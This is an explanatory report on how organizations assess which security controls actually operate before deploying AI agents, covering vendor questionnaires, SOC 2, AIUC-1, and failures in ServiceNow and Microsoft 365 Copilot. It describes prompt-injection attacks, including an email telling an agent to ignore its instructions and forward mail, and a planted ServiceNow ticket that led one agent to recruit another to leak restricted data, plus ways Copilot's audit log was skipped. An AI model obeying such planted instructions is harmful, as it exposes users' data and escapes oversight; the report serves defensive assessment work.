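# Pre-deployment security assessment of AI agents: checking which listed controls operate

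## Controls, control lists and security assessments

A pre-deployment security assessment is a check that an organization makes before it lets an AI agent act on its systems, to find out which controls work in the environment where the agent will run. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Controls are technical or organizational measures that should prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a rule that stops the agent from making payments, a filter on incoming email, or a record of the agent's actions.

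A vendor control list is a checklist, questionnaire, audit report or product page that shows which controls a product offers. Even when the list is accurate, a buyer can't tell from it which controls operate, because some do nothing until the customer switches them on, and some fail even then. How much a buyer can learn from the list depends on what the agent consists of and who manages the settings of each part.

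### The parts of an agent deployment

An agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs a person, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy on the shared drive, and then try again.

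Seven parts make this possible. The model is the trained AI system that interprets the task and picks the next step. Instructions, written in ordinary language, set out the agent's role and limits, for example that it must never submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Tools are the software functions that let the model affect anything beyond its own text. Anthropic points out that without them, the model could read the receipt but not file it. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that the expense system checks before accepting a request. Data is whatever the agent reads, including the receipts and the policy document. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next, and logs record what happened.

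Other publications divide an agent differently. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components, including planning, communication protocols and the controls themselves. Engineers also use the term "harness", which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, so a buyer has to check which sense a vendor's document uses.

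The same model can be fairly safe in one deployment and dangerous in another. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A programming agent that can list file names but needs approval to open a file is low on both, while one that browses the web, writes code and releases it to users unaided is high on both.

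### Prompt injection and the limit that permissions set

Instructions and data both reach a model as text, and the model can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker places text in material that an agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox finds an email telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A human assistant would find the email odd and move on, but a vulnerable model might comply. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email, without a password or access to the company's network.

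The effect of an injection depends on what the agent can do. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the research, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that an injection against a chatbot may produce misleading text, while the same injection against an agent with tools can cause unauthorized code to run, a data leak or an irreversible action. In the inbox example, the same model and the same malicious email can do more or less harm depending on the agent's permissions. If the agent can read mail but has no way to send anything out, the email can do little more than spoil the user's summary. If the agent can also send mail, ten messages can leave the company. If it has access to every employee's mailbox as well, those messages can include other employees' mail.

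On May 1, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In their hypothetical example, an organization, for convenience, gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments.

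In an engineering post, Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every new capability and permission. Anthropic and the agencies both conclude that deployers should limit the possible damage, but they disagree about how much access is reasonable. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service and judges the productivity gain worth the risk. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A security assessment can establish what a given agent is able to reach, which both positions depend on, but it will not settle the disagreement.

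### Who controls each part

At least three parties share responsibility for an agent. The model provider trains the model, the product vendor builds the agent or the platform it runs on, and the customer deploys it. Microsoft tells its customers that how responsibility is divided depends on what they buy. A company can rent computing infrastructure and run everything on top of it, build its own agent on a managed platform, or subscribe to a finished application.

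The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out the division of responsibility in more detail. One of its tables assigns responsibility for each kind of text that reaches the model, which is useful here because prompt injection arrives as text.

| Text reaching the model | Rented infrastructure | Managed platform | Finished application |
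|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Planning and tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The customer's share of responsibility shrinks from left to right but never disappears. Under the same framework, the platform provider supplies the tools for managing identities and access rights, and the deploying organization remains accountable for how they are used. Developers should limit an agent's memory to what the task needs, within data categories that the organization defines. Platforms must offer adjustable settings for keeping and deleting logs, and the customer must decide whether its retention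 rules cover those logs.

CoSAI applies the scheme to a prompt injection that gets past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal information from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for the isolation that should contain the damage. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The deploying organization is responsible for classifying the data, for deciding what the chatbot could reach and for its own incident procedures.

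CoSAI's principle is that every component has exactly one accountable party, but contracts will divide responsibility less neatly. CoSAI's own overview marks most layers of a finished application as shared between provider and customer. Shared layers are a likely place for a control to be left off, because each party can assume the other has handled it. Customers also see less of an agent they buy than of one they build. IMDA advises them to ask vendors for features such as narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, it advises customers to cut the agent's access to sensitive data or look for another product.

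### One audit log in three states

An available control is one that the product offers, whether or not the customer uses it. An enabled control is one that someone has switched on and configured in the customer's environment. An operating control is an enabled control that evidence from that environment shows is working as it should. A vendor's control list is evidence that controls are available. Showing that a control, such as an audit log, is enabled or operating requires evidence that the vendor usually cannot supply alone.

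Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. According to the AWS documentation page *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock can record each call to a model with the time, the caller's identity, the model used, the text sent and the text returned. This logging is off by default. A vendor could therefore truthfully tick "audit logging" because Bedrock offers the feature, even if the log is empty because the customer hasn't turned it on.

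To enable logging, the customer sets up a storage location, gives Bedrock permission to write there, and chooses which types of data to record and where to send them. An AWS command returns the current logging settings, and a dated copy of its output, taken from the account in which the agent will run, is better evidence than an administrator's recollection. The output also needs to come from the geographic region the agent will use, because the setting applies to one region at a time.

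Even when logging is enabled, it can miss an agent entirely, because Bedrock accepts calls at more than one network address and the log covers only one of them. An assessor can test for this by giving the expense agent a receipt from a vendor with an invented name, noting the time, and searching the log for that name. If the entry appears with the right caller and the right text, the log operates for that kind of call. The log records only the model's input and output, so the assessor would need the expense system's own log to see whether that system accepted the claim.

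Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes the same kind of test on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Microsoft's documentation stated that administrative actions were logged by default for every customer. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and monitoring settings, published it and shared it with other users. After half an hour the log showed two types of event. After 24 hours, a wait meant to allow for delays, four documented types were still missing. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users, stopped its conversations from being recorded, published it and extracted its data, and the security team would have had no record of the changes.

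Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it by early October, and Datadog's retest that month found all four events in the log. In November two of them were missing again, and they remained unreliable in later tests. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log monitoring and has an interest in the subject, but it published its procedure, and any customer can repeat it. Customers have good reason to do so, because the disagreement is unresolved and the log may behave differently in their environment than in Microsoft's or Datadog's. Evidence that a control operates also needs a date, because the control can later stop working, as the October and November results show.

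A single successful test can also mislead an assessor. In July 2025 a researcher at the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, normally left a log entry when it summarized a file, but left no record of the access if the user asked it not to link to the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* recounts that the researcher noticed the gap by chance while trying to trigger the log for other purposes. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft fixed the fault without informing customers. An assessor who had asked for one ordinary summary would have found the expected entry and recorded the log as working. Assessors therefore need to vary the request and state in the finding which variations they tested.

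### Operating and sufficient

A control can work as its designers intended and still not be enough. Suppose a filter deletes any incoming email that contains a known injection phrase. An assessor sends ten such emails and the filter deletes them all, so the control operates. An attacker who words the instruction in a new way still gets through, even though the filter is set up correctly and no component has failed.

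The sources, including those with products to sell, agree that safeguards reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not eliminate it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend input filters but say they only partly mitigate common risks. Anthropic trains its models to recognize injections, monitors live traffic and hires outside testers to attack its systems, but writes that even together these safeguards are "not a guarantee". In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) concludes that whoever operates an agent must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Testers can measure how often that happens as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their stated goal.

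Logs have a similar limitation. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the log works throughout, but the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the entries look legitimate and delay discovery. Logging also doesn't prevent a theft, even when it records the theft accurately.

Whether the controls suffice depends on what the agent can do. A filter that misses some attacks may be acceptable for an agent that can only read public documents but not for one that pays suppliers. IMDA prefers limits that do not depend on the model following instructions. Prompt injection can make a model ignore an instruction never to use a certain tool, but an access rule will block the tool whatever the model has read, as long as the rule is operating.

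### Vendor, assessor and approver

The vendor builds the product and describes its controls. The assessor, a person or a team, gathers evidence about those controls in the customer's environment and reports findings. A finding is a documented gap between what a control should do and what the evidence shows. The approver has the authority to allow, restrict or refuse deployment, and is accountable for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after taking the operating controls into account. IMDA holds that some risk always remains, and leaves the organization to decide whether the amount is tolerable.

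CoSAI sorts the evidence an assessor can use into governance records, technical configurations, operational logs, test results and outside attestations. Attestations are mostly evidence of what a product offers, configurations of what someone has enabled, and logs and test results of what operates. US federal assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system. CoSAI's minimum for the provider of an agent platform is a description of the agent's behavior, a description of how people can override it, and an independent audit report. All three come from the vendor's side, and a customer could collect them without learning whether the override works in its own deployment. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI asks for more, including a test of the shutdown switch every month or after each deployment.

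The assessor is kept separate from the approver because an assessor who also had to defend the launch date would be tempted to record a gap as a minor detail, and an approver who never sees the gaps cannot be accountable for them. The approver's decision also does not hold indefinitely. In the procurement scenario, the organization reviewed the agent's permissions only at launch, while other agents came to rely on its output. Reassessment triggers guard against this. A trigger is a change, such as a new model version or a new tool, after which the approver must review the decision.

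For any particular agent, we need to find out which controls are actually running, how they were tested, and what the approver decided based on that evidence.

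## Vendor questionnaires and audit reports: the CSA AI Controls Matrix and SOC 2

Vendors usually document their controls by answering a standard questionnaire themselves or by paying an outside auditor to examine the controls and write a report. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes security standards for cloud services, maintains a detailed questionnaire for AI products. The best-known audit report is the SOC 2, which accounting firms write about software and cloud companies of every kind.

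### The AI Controls Matrix

The CSA's AI Controls Matrix is a catalog of security requirements for AI systems. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists 247 controls in 18 domains, four more controls than in the 2025 original. One domain, model security, has 13 controls against threats such as prompt injection and theft of the trained model. The matrix also contains every control from the CSA's older catalog for cloud services, so much of it concerns ordinary matters such as encryption, staff and data centers.

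The AI Controls Matrix assigns each control an owner from five roles: the model provider, the application provider, the provider of the platform that connects models to other services, the cloud provider and the customer. The CSA publishes separate guidelines for each role on implementing and auditing the controls.

The AI-CAIQ questionnaire has 320 questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample and has a section where vendors can justify their answers and supply evidence. The Alliance grants Level 1 status in its public STAR Registry to any vendor that completes the questionnaire and submits it. One registry entry, the Alliance's *Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026), describes the yes/no questions as a way to document "what security controls exist". A Level 1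 listing is evidence of little more than the availability of those controls.

Level 2 combines automated scoring of the vendor's answers with third-party certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had made submissions, and that Microsoft and Zendesk had reached Level 2.

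### One control, from the questionnaire to the audit

Control AIS-11 reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." A vendor that answers yes states that its product has such boundaries. A buyer can't tell from the answer alone where those boundaries are, what enforces them, or whether anyone has tried to get an agent across them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) sets out six steps for auditing this control. The auditor first asks the vendor for a list of its agents' roles, the software interfaces they can call and the actions they may perform. The auditor then verifies that a technical measure, such as an isolated container or a filter in front of the interfaces, keeps each agent within its limits. The third step is to review the defenses against users who try to reprogram an agent through their input, and the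 fourth is to search the logs for tool calls that nobody approved. Finally, the auditor checks whether sensitive actions need a user's confirmation and whether the vendor has revised the limits after violations.

An auditor who did all of this would have far better evidence than a vendor's "yes" on a questionnaire. If the logs show that the filter blocked a forbidden call last month, the control operated at that time in the vendor's environment. But the depth of the work can vary, because the CSA lets auditors adapt the procedure using their professional judgment, and no step expressly requires them to make an agent attempt something forbidden.

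The customer's audit of the same control is quite different. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the auditor checks that the customer's acceptable-use policy covers agents, that employees receive training, and that approvals of agent tools rest on documented risk assessments. The auditor also checks that the customer monitors how staff use these tools and requires vendors to document the tools. A customer could pass every check even if its agent holds a credential with much wider access than its task requires.

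Another control, IAM-18, should catch this, since it restricts agents to the tools they need. But the vendor's guideline for IAM-18 deals mostly with people, such as who may configure an agent and whether one person controls the whole process. The customer's guideline covers users' consent preferences, identity mapping and anonymization, which have nothing to do with tools and seem to belong to another control. An assessor who followed these guidelines exactly would not find out which tools the agent can use, so it is safer to work from the control's own wording.

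Other parts of the customer guideline are stricter. They direct auditors to confirm that the organization does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and that independent assessments cover the customer's own configuration of AI services. For input filters, the guideline calls for the customer to run regular red-team exercises (simulated attacks) against its own applications. Bregkou's short guide to using the matrix has four steps (scope, select, implement, assess), and the last is to check compliance using the questionnaire. An organization that read only that guide could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the questionnaire completes the assessment.

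### Checklists from security companies

Companies that sell security products publish shorter lists, often as marketing. Aembit, which sells identity and access software for agents, publishes an *Agentic AI Deployment Checklist* with 30 items in ten domains. Readers click an item to confirm that it is in place, and the page keeps a running count. Aembit rates 14 items as high priority, 12 as medium and four as low. It gives high priority to defining which actions an agent may take and low priority to testing how the agent behaves with unexpected inputs and ambiguous instructions, so an organization that followed the ratings would define limits long before testing them. Aembit itself warns, in a note beside the testing item, that defining limits on paper is not the same as verifying them.

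A ticked box on this list shows only that somebody clicked it, since the list has no fields for the person's name, the date, the environment or the evidence. Some items are also true whatever the organization found. For example, a company could honestly tick the item on assessing the agent's exposure to outside content for prompt injection risk even if it found a serious exposure and did nothing about it.

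Okta's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026) has 11 items, which a table matches to capabilities of an identity platform, the product Okta sells. Some items are usefully concrete. For example, Okta suggests that a person approve sensitive operations, such as deleting a database or spending more than $1,000. None of the items calls for testing an agent against prompt injection, and Okta says the checklist is not security or compliance advice.

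A tick beside "authorization" also means something different on each company's list. Okta's item ties what an agent can retrieve to what its human user may see. Aembit wants permissions set for each task, not derived from the user's existing rights. If a finance director's agent could read everything the director can, it would satisfy Okta's item but fail Aembit's. Okta has a separate item on giving each agent the least access it needs, so the companies may not disagree much in practice.

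### SOC 2 reports

An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report after examining a vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The vendor's management describes the system, and the auditor gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

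In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Suppose a vendor's rule is to cancel departing employees' access within one day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor reads the procedure and considers whether it would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the period and compare each person's last day with the date their access ended.

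If two of the 25 kept their access for a week, the auditor records an exception, meaning that a control did not work as described. The auditor can still give a favorable overall opinion after judging the exceptions too minor to change it. A buyer who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions, which appear in the section on tests and results, often with a response from management. A delay in removing access may matter more to one customer than it did to the auditor.

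Unlike a questionnaire, a Type 2 report is evidence that controls operated. However, it covers only the system that the vendor chose to describe, in the vendor's own environment, during a period that has already ended. A vendor may have commissioned a report on its main product and launched its agent afterwards. The report may also exclude companies on which the vendor depends, such as a cloud host or a model provider, so readers have to obtain those companies' own reports. Under the CSA's guideline for vendors, auditors therefore collect SOC 2 reports and check whether AI-specific risks were in scope. The general SOC 2 criteria predate today's agents, and an auditor could test every listed control without sending the agent a malicious email.

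SOC 2 reports also list the controls the vendor expects its customers to run, known as complementary user entity controls. Typical examples are limiting who has an administrator account, removing former employees' access, and reviewing logs. In giving an opinion, the auditor assumes that customers do these things but does not test whether they do. This list may be the most useful part of the report for an assessor, because it shows where the vendor's responsibility ends and gives the customer specific things to check.

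### The allegations against Delve

This evidence is reliable only if an auditor did the work. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells AI software that helps companies obtain certifications and reports such as SOC 2. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that on March 18, 2026, an anonymous Substack author called DeepDelver accused Delve of generating fraudulent audit reports. DeepDelver claimed to have worked at a former Delve client. The American Bazaar quotes the post as accusing Delve of "producing fake evidence" and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped them, while telling clients they had complied in full. According to Analytics Drift, DeepDelver also alleged that 493 of 494 Delve SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical and contained the same grammatical errors.

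Delve denied the accusations and said the post contained inaccurate claims. It said that it supplies software and that independent auditors issue the final reports.

Some overlap between reports is normal, because auditors reuse standard wording and small software companies often run similar systems. But company descriptions and test results should differ from one report to the next. If the figure is right, it is hard to reconcile with hundreds of separate examinations. In its reply, Delve said more about who signed the reports than about what the signatories did before signing. Software can legitimately collect evidence for an audit, but the auditor has to reach the conclusions independently.

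Delve has since lost its place at Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split, and that another investor, Insight Partners, deleted posts about its investment before restoring the main one. Investors can leave a company to protect their own reputations, so these moves do not show whether the allegations are true.

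RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) describes a wider problem, comparing the market for these reports to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in compliance and stands to gain if buyers become more selective about auditors. A buyer can still take some precautions with little effort: look up the auditing firm's license, check that the system description matches the product on sale, and see whether the tests are specific to that product.

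### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Unlike SOC 2, it covers the agent itself and includes recurring technical tests. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in July that certified companies could now display an AIUC-1 mark on their registry listings.

Bregkou's comparison found that the version of AIUC-1 from the second quarter of 2026 fully covers 70 of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix, partly covers 73 and does not cover 104. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of those 104 to SOC 2 and ISO standards, including controls on physical security and business continuity. One of the other seven requires mechanisms that help the model distinguish instructions from data, which is a defense against prompt injection. The CSA measured AIUC-1 against its own matrix,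 so the count doesn't include anything AIUC-1 requires that the matrix lacks. A buyer who wants assurance about both the agent and the company behind it would need both AIUC-1 and SOC 2.

| Evidence | Who judges the vendor | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ, Level 1 | The vendor | Answers about the vendor's controls | Date of the answers |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accounting firm | Design of controls in the described system | One date |
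| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accounting firm | Design and operation of those controls | A past period |
| AIUC-1 | Third-party assessor | Controls and technical tests of the agent | Repeated tests |

AIUC-1 is the closest of these to a security assessment because its tests are repeated, but the certificate is issued to the vendor, and the customer decides what to connect to the agent. If the customer gives a certified agent an extra tool or a more powerful credential, the tests may not have covered the resulting deployment.

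### The case for vendor control lists

Lists are still useful, first because they spare customers the cost of testing everything themselves. A vendor can answer the 320 questions once and publish the answers for every prospective customer, including small firms that could never assess each product they consider. FedRAMP, the US government's authorization program for cloud services, similarly lets agencies reuse security reviews.

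A shared list also lets buyers compare products by their vendors' answers to the same question, such as one about agent boundaries, which is difficult with product brochures. *AI Vendor Security Questionnaire* (Nakash, 2026) proposes setting a red-flag answer and a scoring rule for every question in advance, so that the responses lead to a decision to approve, approve with conditions, run a pilot or decline. Negative answers are especially useful because a vendor has little reason to deny having a control that it has. A "no" can therefore rule out a product in minutes.

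The strongest reason to rely on a vendor's attestations is that customers can't inspect some of its systems. A customer can't walk through the vendor's data center, screen its staff or watch how it stores the trained model. It also can't safely test whether the vendor keeps customers' data separate, because the obvious test is to try to read another customer's data. The CSA's guideline for customers allows for this by having the auditor check whether the customer has assessed that separation through contracts, SOC reports, attestations or technical documents. Tests in the customer's own environment also won't show whether the vendor trains models on the customer's data. For questions like these, a careful attestation may be the best evidence a customer can get.

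### What lists cannot show about a customer's configuration

Nakash calls questionnaire answers "claims made on one day about a product that changes weekly" and recommends checking them against live data from the customer's environment. His employer, Reco, sells security monitoring, but he is right that the answers go out of date. Updating them more often still wouldn't show how a particular customer has configured the product, because the vendor gives all its customers the same answers and their settings differ.

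The CSA's guideline for vendors on control LOG-08, which covers removing sensitive data from logs, shows how this happens. Customers opt in to the measure. The auditor confirms that the product offers it and checks that the logs of customers who have opted in contain only permitted information. But the vendor's policy may forbid the auditor to read logs that customers control. In that case the auditor cites the policy and skips the check, although the auditor can sometimes use logs from a test environment instead. A vendor can therefore pass the audit without the auditor seeing the control work for any customer.

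A vendor's list also cannot show which credentials the customer's administrator gave the agent, which mailboxes and databases the agent can open, or whether someone recently widened its permissions. The customer can find those facts in its own accounts.

An assessor can still use the list to decide what to look for. If a vendor answers yes on agent boundaries, the assessor can ask which tools the agent in this deployment can call, with which credential, and what happens when it tries to call another. For each control that a SOC 2 report leaves to customers, the assessor can inspect the setting and then test it, since some controls fail even when enabled.

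## Controls switched off or failing in ServiceNow and Microsoft 365 Copilot

ServiceNow and Microsoft could both truthfully list security controls for their AI products that were not in use or not fully working. In 2025 a researcher got ServiceNow's agents to leak data from a system that was not using some of the available protections. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers had switched on a rule to keep confidential email away from the assistant and a log to record which files it opened, but for a time neither worked fully. A customer could have found all three gaps with fairly simple tests in its own environment.

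### How one ServiceNow agent enlisted another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run internal services such as IT help desks, and its Now Assist agents can read, sort and update the tickets employees file. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud applications, published an attack in which one agent gets another to do something it can't do alone. Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found it, calls this a second-order prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions in a record that an agent working for a user with greater access will read later, without ever interacting with that agent directly.

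The attack relied on three default settings:

- Both of the AI models that customers could choose for conversations supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find and call one another.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents published to the same chat channel in one team, and agents in a team can call one another.
- ServiceNow marked every newly published agent as discoverable.

When an agent can't finish a task, a background component called the Orchestrator searches the team for a discoverable agent that can. AppOmni says most administrators don't know the Orchestrator exists.

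Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads incident tickets and categorizes them, and the other can read, create and update records. He also created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket and used its description to tell any agent reading it to copy in the text of a second ticket, which the user wasn't allowed to open. He added that an agent unable to do this could look for others that could.

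When the administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket, it brought in the record-editing agent, which copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's access rules had correctly kept the attacker out of the restricted ticket, but they let the administrator's agent in because an agent runs with the rights of whoever started it, unless the customer configures it otherwise. With more elaborate instructions, Costello also got an agent to give a user the administrator role, and on a system with outgoing email he could send data outside.

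### The protections ServiceNow offered

ServiceNow had several controls that bear on this attack.

| Control | What ServiceNow offered | What the administrator would see | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Limits on who can read each ticket | The low-privileged user shut out of the restricted ticket | The agent read it with the administrator's rights |
| Prompt injection protection | Detection and logging, with blocking as an option | Protection switched on | The attack succeeded |
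| Supervised mode | A person's approval before a tool acts | An execution mode for each tool | The tools ran without approval |
| Teams | Separate groups of agents | Both agents in one team | One agent enlisted the other |

AppOmni reports that the prompt injection protection was on throughout, but not whether Costello had set it to block attacks or only to log them. ServiceNow's July help page *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025) describes blocking as an optional addition to logging. An undated edition of the page explains that "enabled by default" means the product logs attempts. If Costello kept that setting, the protection may have detected the attack and let it through, and we learn little from his test about how well blocking works. If he chose blocking, the protection missed the attack. An administrator who saw only that the protection was on could easily have assumed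 that it stopped attacks.

Supervised mode would have been a stronger defense. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that this mode requires a person to approve sensitive actions, and that the customer can configure it when setting up a tool. AppOmni found that these attacks succeed only when tools run without approval, and it recommends supervision for every tool that can change records or send email. Supervision takes staff time, and it works only if the person approving notices that copying one ticket into another has nothing to do with categorizing a ticket.

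A related system-wide property can make all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) gives its default value as false, the safer setting. An assessor who checked only this property would still not know which tools run without approval.

Customers could also put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that edits them. AppOmni says this limits the damage to what the agents in one team can do, though the risk remains. Role masking restricts the roles an agent can use while it runs its tools, and ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* (2025) describes it as a way to limit an agent's privileges. An agent that couldn't use the administrator's full rights could have leaked less data.

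The October 2025 reference lists other protections that were off or weakened by default. ServiceNow's Guardian feature, which includes the prompt injection protection, did not check calls to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software. A kill switch for runaway agents only gave warnings. Setting it to enforce would probably not have stopped Costello, because its default thresholds start at 25 records and he needed two tickets.

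### ServiceNow's reply

AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's security team told it the behavior was intended. ServiceNow also clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such choices to customers. In an undated Q&A for ServiceNow, Ashley Snyder explains that guardrails were not on by default because the company wanted to give customers choice and flexibility. A company that uses agents to process thousands of routine tickets may not want a filter to interrupt the agents or a person to approve every update. Running ServiceNow's help-desk agents autonomously also takes deliberate setup, since customers have to copy the supplied workflow, then activate the copy and each agent in it.

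That argument is weaker for agent discovery, because an administrator who publishes two agents for separate jobs may never have decided that they should work together. AppOmni says customers often don't realize ServiceNow has grouped their agents.

On November 19, AppOmni (2025) launched a product to monitor ServiceNow's agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the problem. But it described the settings and the malicious text in enough detail for customers to try the attack themselves. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of agent products hosted at MIT, found no published third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents, so customers have few other tests to rely on. A customer with these settings is exposed whether or not the behavior counts as a defect, so the distinction matters little to an assessor.

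ServiceNow has since tightened at least one default. According to *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026), updated in March, the protection now blocks and logs attacks it rates as medium severity or higher. The exceptions are platform skills and custom skills, where customers configure the protection themselves, so functions a customer has built may still lack it. But the screenshot on the same page shows the log-only option selected, and *Now Assist Guardian* still describes logging as the default and blocking as optional. Because the documentation is inconsistent, the assessor has to check the live setting.

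### Reading the settings and planting a ticket

An assessor can read most of these settings without administrator rights, because ServiceNow has a view-only role that covers all its agent tables. The tables show which agents share a team and which tools each agent has. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes a screen that shows whether an agent is discoverable. The assessor checks whether each team includes both an agent that reads text written by other people and one that can change records or send messages, as the team in Costello's setup did. The assessor also notes each tool's execution mode and whether the prompt injection protection blocks injections or only logs them.

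If the settings allow the attack, the assessor can use planted data to test whether it succeeds. Planted data is invented information that exists in only one place, so if it turns up somewhere else, the assessor knows where it came from. For example, on a test copy of the system with the same settings, the assessor writes "Heron account 7714" in a restricted ticket. The assessor then files a second ticket from a low-privileged account, with instructions like Costello's, and asks the agent to categorize that ticket while logged in as an administrator. If "Heron account 7714" appears in the second ticket, the data has crossed a boundary that the access rules should have protected. ServiceNow's table of tool executions, which keeps entries for 13 months, should show which tools ran.

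If the phrase does not leak, the assessor should repeat the test with different wording, because a model may refuse one version of an instruction and follow another. If it leaks, the administrator can separate the agents or turn on supervised mode, and the assessor can rerun the test to see whether the change stopped the leak.

### Confidential email in Copilot

Customers affected by the two Microsoft faults had the right settings.

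| Control | What Microsoft's documentation offered | What the administrator would see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-loss rule | Copilot does not use the content of emails with a chosen label | The rule switched on, the label on the email | Copilot summarized labeled emails in two folders |
| Audit log | A reference to every file or email that Copilot accessed | Auditing switched on, entries for ordinary requests | The log omitted the file if the user asked for no link |

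The data-loss rule depends on sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" on emails and files. A customer chooses a label and tells Copilot not to process anything with that label. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot may still list a labeled item as a source but must not use its contents. Microsoft extended the rule to email between June and September 2025, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, so the control was fairly new when it failed.

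On February 3, 2026, Microsoft issued an alert about the fault. A code error had allowed Copilot Chat to use labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders seem to have been unaffected. According to The Stack, Microsoft identified the error and began deploying a fix within three hours of first logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft dated the start of the problem to January 21. On February 19, the fix had still not reached all customers.

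Microsoft may have released a faulty update on January 21, or customers may have started to complain that day. Office 365 IT Pros treats it as the date of the first customer reports, which would mean the fault was older.

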